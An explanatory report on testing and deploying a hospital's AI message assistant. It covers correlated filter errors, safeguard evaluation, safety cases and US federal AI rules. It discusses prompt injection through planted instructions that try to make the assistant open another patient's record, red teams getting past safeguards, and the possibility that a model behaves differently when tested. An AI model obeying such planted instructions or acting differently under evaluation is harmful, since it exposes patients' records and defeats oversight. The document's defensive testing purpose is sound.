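### How often language models make the same mistake

Recent measurements suggest that stacking filters from different companies reduces shared blind spots less than a deployer might expect, because language models tend to make the same errors.

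*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, so changing vendors removes little of the overlap.

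*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

That last figure is more encouraging for filters than for legal advice. Someone with 15 conflicting answers doesn't know which to believe, but a hospital can send a message to a nurse if any one of its filters flags it. A deployer that stacks filters should use this rule rather than a majority vote, which would let a vague threat through whenever most of the filters missed it. Stacking also produces more false alarms, because each filter adds its own. Adding OpenAI's filter to Llama Guard would raise the false alarm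 rate from 7.4 percent to at most 7.6 percent, but it could prevent at most the 0.3 misses a day that Llama Guard leaves.

These studies don't show how often two filters miss the same threat. They mostly measure how often models agree when both are wrong, and two filters that both miss a threat always agree, because each has labeled it harmless. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer, reporting that all 37 models in a test missed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions. Even if each model had been wrong 80 percent of the time, independent errors would have led all 37 to miss only about three questions. But flaws in the test caused some of the agreement, and deployers who write their own test cases risk the same problem.

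Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that screened the same applicants for the same kind of job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. An applicant whom every model rejects resembles a threat that every filter misses, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable and therefore correctly rejected.

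The direction of the effect is clear, but a hospital can't use these numbers to work out how often its own filters miss the same threats. It has to run its filters on the same local test cases and count the threats that all of them miss. Adding more filters of the same kind also helps only up to a limit. Ray shows that no combination of judges can do better than the best possible use of the information they all read. A control that adds new information, such as the patient's answer to a direct question, doesn't have that limit.

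### The hospital with OpenAI's filter

The table follows one day's threats through the hospital's controls. The recall of OpenAI's filter comes from MedHarm, and the effects of the other controls are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Patients in danger still missed | Planted instructions still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats arrive | 20 in 10,000 messages | 15 | 5 |
| OpenAI's filter | Recall of 46% for both kinds | 8.1 | 2.7 |
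| Draft-only operation | Neutralises 80% of planted instructions and helps no patients | 8.1 | 0.54 |
| Clerks review every draft | 30% of the missed patients are shared blind spots; clerks catch 60% of the others | 4.70 | 0.54 |
| Next-day sweep | Finds half of the remaining patients, late | 2.35 never found | 0.54 |

Under the table's assumptions, 30 percent of the 8.1 patients the filter misses each day, or 2.43, wrote messages that clerks never recognise as dangerous. Clerks catch 60 percent of the other 5.67 and miss 2.27, so 4.70 patients a day remain. That is 45 percent more than the 3.24 that would remain if clerks' misses were independent of the filter's and they caught 60 percent of all 8.1. This correction works like the beta factor, except that it applies to a filter and a clerk instead of two identical devices.

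Whether the hospital needs the correction depends on how it measured the 60 percent. If it used seeded tests modelled on the filter's real misses, the result already includes the shared blind spots and 3.24 is the right figure. If the tests used threats of every kind, including obvious ones, the clerks' score is too high and the hospital has to correct it.

For planted instructions, the table includes no separate risk reduction for review by clerks. Draft-only operation works partly because a clerk reads the draft before sending it, so a second reduction for review would count the same person twice. The fuel-depot analyses included this error among others.

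The sweep halves the number of patients who are never found, but it doesn't change how many get help in time. The hospital should therefore report both numbers for patients in danger, 4.70 a day not recognised in time and 2.35 never found, and use the first to judge whether its controls are good enough.

The calculation also assumes that staff handle every flagged threat correctly. OpenAI's filter flags 6.9 patients in danger a day. The lowest failure rate the British report accepts for comparable alarms is one in ten. If nurses mistakenly dismissed that share of the alerts, another 0.69 patients a day would go without help, and the total would rise from 4.70 to 5.39. The sweep wouldn't find these patients, because it searches only messages that the filter labelled harmless.

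### The same day with Llama Guard

Before any other control is applied, Llama Guard misses 0.3 threats a day and OpenAI's filter misses 10.8. But flagging a threat prevents harm only if someone recognises it as real, and nurses using Llama Guard have to pick out 19.7 real threats from about 760 alerts.

| Real alerts that nurses recognise | Threats lost per day, OpenAI's filter | Threats lost per day, Llama Guard |
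|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 14.5 | 8.2 |

Real threats are much rarer among Llama Guard's alerts, so nurses will probably recognise a smaller share of them, and the hospital shouldn't simply compare the two filters along the same row. If nurses recognise 60 percent of the real alerts from Llama Guard, the hospital still misses fewer threats than it would with OpenAI's filter and nurses who recognise every real alert. It would miss more with Llama Guard only if nurses recognised less than about 47 percent. Llama Guard would take up about 38 hours of nurses' time a day, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's filter.

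Llama Guard may not keep its lead over OpenAI's filter on planted instructions. At the much lower recall that Fomin measured, it would miss 3.6 of the 5 planted instructions each day. Draft-only operation would reduce this to about 0.7, slightly more than the 0.54 that remain with OpenAI's filter. The hospital could sensibly choose Llama Guard to detect patients in danger, but would still need access limits against planted instructions.

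### Which assumption matters most

The British report requires a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when the assumptions do. The next table does this for the patients whom the hospital, using OpenAI's filter, doesn't recognise in time, changing one assumption at a time. The range for the filter's recall is the uncertainty left after one month of sampling, and the other ranges are judgements.

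| Assumption | Original value | Range | Patients not recognised in time (originally 4.70 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's recall | 46% | 72% to 30% | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| Shared blind spots, as a share of missed patients | 30% | 0% to 60% | 3.2 to 6.2 |
| Other missed patients whom clerks catch | 60% | 80% to 30% | 3.6 to 6.4 |
| Real alerts that nurses recognise | 100% | 100% to 60% | 4.7 to 7.5 |
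| Remaining patients whom the sweep finds | 50% | 75% to 25% | 4.7 (no change) |

The filter's recall changes the result most, by 3.7 patients a day, though three other assumptions each change it by nearly 3. The worst single outcome occurs when nurses handle alerts poorly, a factor the original calculation left out. With Llama Guard, this factor matters far more than any other, because lowering nurses' recognition from 95 to 60 percent raises the loss from 1.3 to 8.2 threats a day. A hospital choosing Llama Guard should measure how well its nurses handle alerts before working further on the filter.

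The harm per threat is even less certain than any of these. With 4.70 delayed patients a day, about 34 a year suffer a lasting injury if the rate is one in 50, and three or four if it is one in 500. This uncertainty greatly affects whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it matters little when the hospital compares two ways of protecting the same patients, because it scales both results equally.

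A single figure such as 4.70 doesn't show any of this. The two decimal places help readers follow the arithmetic, but the hospital doesn't know the true number nearly that precisely. It would fail to recognise 0.8 of the 15 patients a day in time if every assumption in the table took its best value, and 11.0 if every one took its worst. Either extreme is unlikely, though the bad values could well occur together, because a staff shortage would make both clerks and nurses less careful.

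The overlap between controls will probably remain the hardest part to estimate. Even for industrial equipment, engineers usually know a good deal about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). The paper therefore uses a range of possible values for the shared failures. The hospital can likewise report about five patients a day, with a range from one to eleven, and list the assumptions behind the estimate. The range should narrow as the hospital replaces guesses with its own measurements.

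## Testing the controls and deciding whether to deploy

The hospital's estimate that it would each day fail to recognise about five patients in danger is based largely on assumptions. Before the assistant drafts replies to real patients, the hospital has to test those assumptions, and a named person has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, sets out five steps for developers. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The list should cover safeguards that keep people out, safeguards that stop users from making the system behave harmfully, and maintenance that keeps both working. Maintenance is easy to forget,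 and at the hospital it would include a nightly check that the log is still recording.

The principles cover technical safeguards against people who misuse AI. However, a patient with a tight chest is not misusing the system, and much of the hospital's protection comes from clerks and nurses. A deployer therefore needs a sequence of tests that also covers staff.

| Step | Measure | Pass condition | Sign of a false pass |
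|---|---|---|---|
| State the harm each control must prevent | Share of urgent and high-priority misses with a written limit | All of them | The text describes an activity, such as "staff review messages", so no result could count as failure |
| Test each control alone | Share of test cases it stops with the other controls off | The limit written for that control | Something else stopped the case, or the logs exist but nobody can search them |
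| Test the whole chain as if the filter had missed | Share of cases in which help arrives in time | At the hospital, 63 percent | The test cases are easier than real misses |
| Run seeded tests in live use | Catch rate and false alarms, by reviewer and shift | The rate that the written limit requires, on every shift | Staff have "reviewed" every draft, but they approve everything |
| Rehearse an incident | Time until staff stop the harm and reach the people affected | Within the written deadline, at night or on a weekend | Participants knew the date, or described the log search without doing it |
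| Record the remaining risk | Whether the record gives a range, the assumptions, a name and an expiry date | Someone with the power to refuse has signed it | The person who signed needs the project to launch |

### Setting the limit before the test

The AI Security Institute advises developers to turn a policy about what users may not do into a requirement about what the safeguards must prevent, and to state the assumptions behind it. The hospital can do the same with its own policies. For example, it can replace "The assistant does not replace urgent care", which is impossible to test, with "A nurse phones at least 80 percent of patients in danger within an hour of their message". Two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the hospital had met the second requirement.

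The hospital needs a reason for choosing 80 percent. Suppose that before it bought the assistant, clerks wrote every reply, and tests show that they got 12 of every 15 patients in danger to a nurse in time. Under the old process, 3 patients a day therefore did not reach a nurse in time, and the hospital decides that the new process must not miss more than that. It does not set the limit at zero because no process that involves reading 10,000 messages a day could meet that limit, and staff would soon ignore it.

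The hospital should write down the limit before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the project and then measures 70 percent will find reasons to accept that figure.

### Testing controls alone and together

A control can appear to pass a test when something else stopped the attack. Suppose security staff plant a harmless test instruction that tells the assistant to open a second patient's record, and the record stays closed. The access limit may have worked, or the model may have ignored the instruction, in which case the limit was not tested. To test the limit itself, staff should switch off the filter, send the request for the record directly to the database with the assistant's permissions, and confirm in the log that the database refused it.

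*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that tests account bans separately from its other safeguards. The developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards. Repeated bans would leave the testers less time to look for other weaknesses, so the system only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer uses that result to set the penalty.

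Logs need a separate test. A colleague sends a test message from a fictitious patient. Three weeks later, a nurse who knows only roughly what the message was about has to find it, identify the sender and list every document the assistant read. If this takes a day and a call to the vendor, the logs do not work as a control.

The next test covers the whole chain. In a copy of the system with fictitious patients, engineers make the software ignore the filter and treat every test message as harmless. Clerks and nurses then do their usual work. OpenAI's filter catches 6.9 of the 15 patients in danger, so to reach 12 the other controls have to catch at least 5.1 of the 8.1 it misses, or 63 percent. Like the seeds, the test cases should resemble messages the filter has missed.

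Suppose the hospital runs 300 such cases. Clerks notice 140 of them, and nurses phone 126 of those patients in time, or 42 percent of all cases. That matches the share assumed in the earlier calculation and is well short of 63 percent. The other 14 alerts reach a nurse's queue after her shift has ended. Separate tests of the clerks and the nurses during office hours would not reveal these late alerts, because both groups do their jobs.

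### Live tests and a rehearsal

People behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the hospital also needs results from ordinary working days. It can get them from the seeded tests it already uses to train and measure clerks, as long as some seeds go on from the clerk to the nurse and end with a call to a test number.

These results can be misleading if a clerk approves every draft within seconds, or escalates everything and so catches every seed. The hospital can detect both by recording false alarms and reading times as well as the catch rate. It should also check whether clerks have learned to recognise the seeds, for instance because the fictitious patients all registered in the same week. A sudden jump in the catch rate for seeds, with no increase in the number of real patients found, suggests that they have.

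A rehearsal tests what happens once a control has failed. Clymer and colleagues recommend in a footnote that developers run such drills before deployment to confirm they can fix a problem within the time they have planned.

At the hospital, the drill could start on a Saturday evening with a message from the vendor that the filter version in use since Tuesday misses chest symptoms. Staff then have to stop the drafts, find the affected patients among almost 50,000 messages and start phoning them. If the search returns one message in 200, as the earlier sweep did, they have about 250 to read, which would take one nurse a little over four hours. The organiser should choose a weekend when the person who built the search is away.

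The drill also includes switching the assistant off. A hospital that has cut its staff because of the assistant may find that it cannot answer Sunday's 10,000 messages without it, in which case nobody will dare to switch it off.

### Who accepts the risk

The written record should estimate how many people the hospital will still fail each day, and give the range and the assumptions that most affect the estimate. It should also include the objections of a reviewer who did not help build the system. The chief medical officer could sign for the risk to patients in danger, and the head of security for the risk from planted instructions. Both need the authority to refuse. A committee's signature is weaker because each member can assume another checked the numbers.

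### How a safety case connects the evidence

After the six sets of tests, someone still has to decide whether to deploy. Engineers in other high-risk fields connect such test results in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

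Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote their argument for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise this risk above a set threshold. That claim depends on several smaller ones: that only one route to harm matters, that the tests do not underestimate the risk over the coming month, that the company will correct any problem within that month, and that the safeguards stay in place.

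The central evidence is how long the red team needs to get harmful requests answered. To convert that time into risk, the paper uses a model that can be summarised as:

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long different people will keep trying. Suppose someone needs 40 answers and can use two a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting the answers past the safeguards adds 30 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 50 days, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. The company calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

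The argument also depends on assumptions the company must defend. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people they imitate and must gain nothing from a launch, so they may not own shares in the company. The test requests must resemble real ones, and the AI model must behave the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their risk model are false, but they believe the company can choose values that err on the side of caution. They call the risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is useful because it shows which measurement supports which claim, so a reader can see what fails when a measurement changes.

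Monitoring after launch may contradict the case, so the company keeps testing. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where someone suddenly discovers a way past all the safeguards, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so one month would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues note that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and the simulation uses example values.

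A month would be far too long for the hospital. It estimates from its tests that failures would affect 4.70 patients a day against a limit of 3, so over a month's delay about 51 patients more than the limit allows would go without timely help. Clymer and colleagues warn that their method does not suit harms that happen quickly or that take only a few requests, and a missed heart attack fits both descriptions. The hospital can keep the method's structure but needs to respond within minutes or hours.

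| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would contradict it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse phones at least 80 percent of patients in danger within an hour | Chain test and seeded tests | Test messages resemble real misses | A lower monthly result, or a missed emergency unlike any test message | Stop drafts the same day; clerks write the replies |
| Planted instructions cannot open another patient's record | Access test with the filter off | Every route to the records has the same access limits | A log entry showing that the assistant opened one | Disconnect the assistant from the records at once |
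| Staff can find the patients affected by a new kind of miss within five hours | Weekend rehearsal | The log is complete | A test message missing from the log | Stop drafts until logging works |

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case as ongoing work, because threats, capabilities and the benefits of deployment all change. A hospital that files its safety case away after launch can no longer use it to detect when the deployment has become too risky.

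### What a deployer can test without the developer

A hospital, law firm or agency can set its own limits, test its access controls, run seeded tests, rehearse an incident and refuse to deploy without seeing inside the model. The chain test may need the vendor's help if the filter is built into the model's service. Without a test mode from the vendor, the hospital can then use only imitations that the filter has already missed. If the filter is a separate service, the hospital's software can ignore its result on test messages.

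A deployer cannot carry out other parts of the example safety case. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example grades each answer against what the model would say without safeguards, but customers never get that version of the model. The developer also retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered weaknesses. Only the developer can properly investigate whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested. A deployer should ask for the developer's written justification on these points. The AI Security Institute encourages developers to share their justifications with relevant outsiders and to publish versions with sensitive details removed.

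In *Memo 25-21* (2025), also called M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. An agency without access to the code, model or data must query the service and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The first method is safer because it keeps the test cases from the vendor. The memo itself encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't rely directly on the test data to train their systems.

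A deployer also has to know which filters it is testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a later OMB memo on political neutrality in language models describes what agencies may require a vendor to disclose when it resells another company's model, including any classifiers and filters the vendor has added. A hospital could require the same disclosures in its contract.

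Published tests of well-known chatbots cannot replace local tests. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of four platforms, each tested on a single attack scenario. These results show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen. According to MeriTalk (2026), the office agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

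### What regulators and professional bodies demand

M-25-21 sets the most detailed requirements, but it binds only federal agencies and exempts national security systems. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or significant effect on matters such as health, safety or access to government services. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists the healthcare uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. A federal agency's benefits assistant would probably qualify too. It would not automatically be exempt if a caseworker approved each letter, because under the memo AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

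For such systems, OMB requires testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, and a way for affected people to appeal to a human. The assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process, just as the hospital uses its clerks' earlier performance as the limit. A reviewer who was not involved in development must comment on the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must see those comments and sign. An agency that can't meet the requirements must safely stop using the AI.

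Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records show what a false pass can look like. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that auditors examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment. Staff said they had checked data quality for all five, but only one had records of the testing. The undocumented checks may well have been good, but people outside the teams couldn't tell, and nobody could repeat the checks after a change.

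The larger weakness is that agencies decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. The Small Business Administration tested a system for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Agency managers told the inspector general that the system was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. In August 2026, the government's human resources office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

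OMB also lets agencies waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but an official must recertify each waiver every year. The Department of Homeland Security has since let its chief AI officer waive any part of the department's own AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide rules (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*).

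Small, short pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. A pilot without incidents is weak evidence about rare threats. If the hospital tried its assistant on 500 messages a day for four weeks, only about 21 would come from patients in danger. At the failure rate in the hospital's calculation, the assistant would fail six or seven of those patients, and the hospital might not hear about any of them.

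Hospitals face less strict demands. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. The guidance calls for clear governance, risk and bias assessment, monitoring after deployment and reporting of safety events, but it is voluntary. A hospital can use it as a checklist but must decide for itself how many missed patients it will accept.

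Bar associations regulate lawyers and leave the choice of tools to firms. The American Bar Association's model rules apply only where a state adopts them. They require lawyers to be competent, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and to supervise the colleagues and assistants working for them. No rule requires a firm to test an AI system before using it or to renew its approval. But when a false citation reaches a judge, the lawyer who signed the brief is accountable for it. A supervising partner can use test results to help show that relying on the system was reasonable, but she still has to check the brief.

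None of the three sets a maximum miss rate, so a federal agency, a hospital or a law firm could meet every requirement and still deploy a system that misses most of the threats it was supposed to catch.

### Deploy, narrow or refuse

The hospital therefore needs its own rule, applied separately to patients in danger and to planted instructions:

- Deploy if the result meets the limit even at the unfavourable end of its range, and no step shows a sign of a false pass.
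- Narrow the use if the full system fails but a smaller version passes the same tests.
- Refuse if no useful version passes, or if the hospital cannot test a control on which the result depends.

With OpenAI's filter and clerks who review finished drafts, the hospital fails 4.70 patients a day, with a range of about 1 to 11. This exceeds the limit of 3, so the hospital cannot deploy the full system.

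The hospital can try changing the order of work. In the narrower version, a clerk reads each message before the assistant drafts a reply and sends every new symptom to a nurse. The assistant drafts replies only to messages that both the clerk and the filter have passed. If clerks read as carefully as they did before the hospital had the assistant, they miss 3 of the 15 patients. The system then fails only the patients whom both the clerks and the filter miss, which is at most 3, or about 1.6 if the clerks and the filter miss patients independently. Clerks still have to read every message, so the assistant saves them only the writing, and the extra step takes about 14 hours of work a day.

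Clerks who know that a filter is also checking may read faster and miss more. The hospital should therefore run the seeded tests on the new arrangement for a month while clerks still write the replies. It should allow drafts only if the clerks' own catch rate stays at 80 percent or above.

The hospital could also switch to Llama Guard. This could meet the limit without changing the clerks' work if the filter's recall of 98.6 percent held for patients in danger and nurses recognised at least 81 percent of the real alerts among some 760 a day. The hospital has measured neither rate on its own messages, so this is an option for a later decision.

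The hospital can't use the old process to set a limit for planted instructions, because clerks don't obey commands hidden in a referral letter. It instead sets an absolute limit that no message may expose another patient's record. The 0.54 harmful instructions a day in the earlier calculation would violate that limit, so the database lets the assistant open only the sender's record. Even if 300 simulated attacks all fail with the filter off, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, so someone should also inspect the permissions directly. An attacker could still distort the reply to the sender, and the clerk who approves the reply has to catch that.

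The same rule leads to different decisions elsewhere. The law firm can deploy its letter-writing assistant if tests confirm that it cannot open confidential notes and a lawyer reads every letter. A test on old claims might show the benefits agency that its caseworkers sign off on most of the refusals the assistant drafts wrongly. The agency could then let the assistant draft only approvals, since a wrong approval costs public money but a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home. A firm whose vendor won't let it search the logs should not use the assistant to review evidence, because it could not find the summaries affected by a planted instruction.

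### When the decision expires

If the hospital's two officers sign on 1 December 2026, their approval should end on 31 May 2027. The hospital keeps the full text of messages for six months, so whoever considers the renewal can still search nearly the whole period for threats the filter missed. On the expiry date the assistant stops drafting unless both officers sign again, because a busy hospital would otherwise let the date pass.

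Some changes should reopen the decision sooner. OMB's definition of a significant modification is a good test because it covers any change to a system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The change can also happen outside the hospital. For example, the AI Security Institute says the discovery of new ways around safeguards can call for another round of testing.

| Event | Tests to repeat | What happens meanwhile |
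|---|---|---|
| A new filter version, threshold or prompt | Local recall test, then the chain test | The old version stays in use |
| A new model | Chain test and access test | The old model stays in use |
| A new user group, such as parents writing about children | All of them, since both the emergencies and the wording differ | Clerks answer that group without drafts |
| Access to new records or tools | Access test with the filter off, and a rehearsal | The new access stays off |
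| Fewer clerks, or far more messages | Seeded tests on every shift | Replies wait, and clerks keep the same pace |
| A seeded result below 80 percent, or a new kind of missed emergency | Chain test with new cases, and a sweep of the logs | Drafts stop |

The first two rows depend on the vendor. Some vendors update a model or filter without telling customers, which would leave the hospital relying on tests of a system it no longer has. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before each change and to keep the old version available long enough for the hospital to test the new one. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can run a fixed set of test messages every night and treat any unexplained shift in the scores as a sign of a new version.
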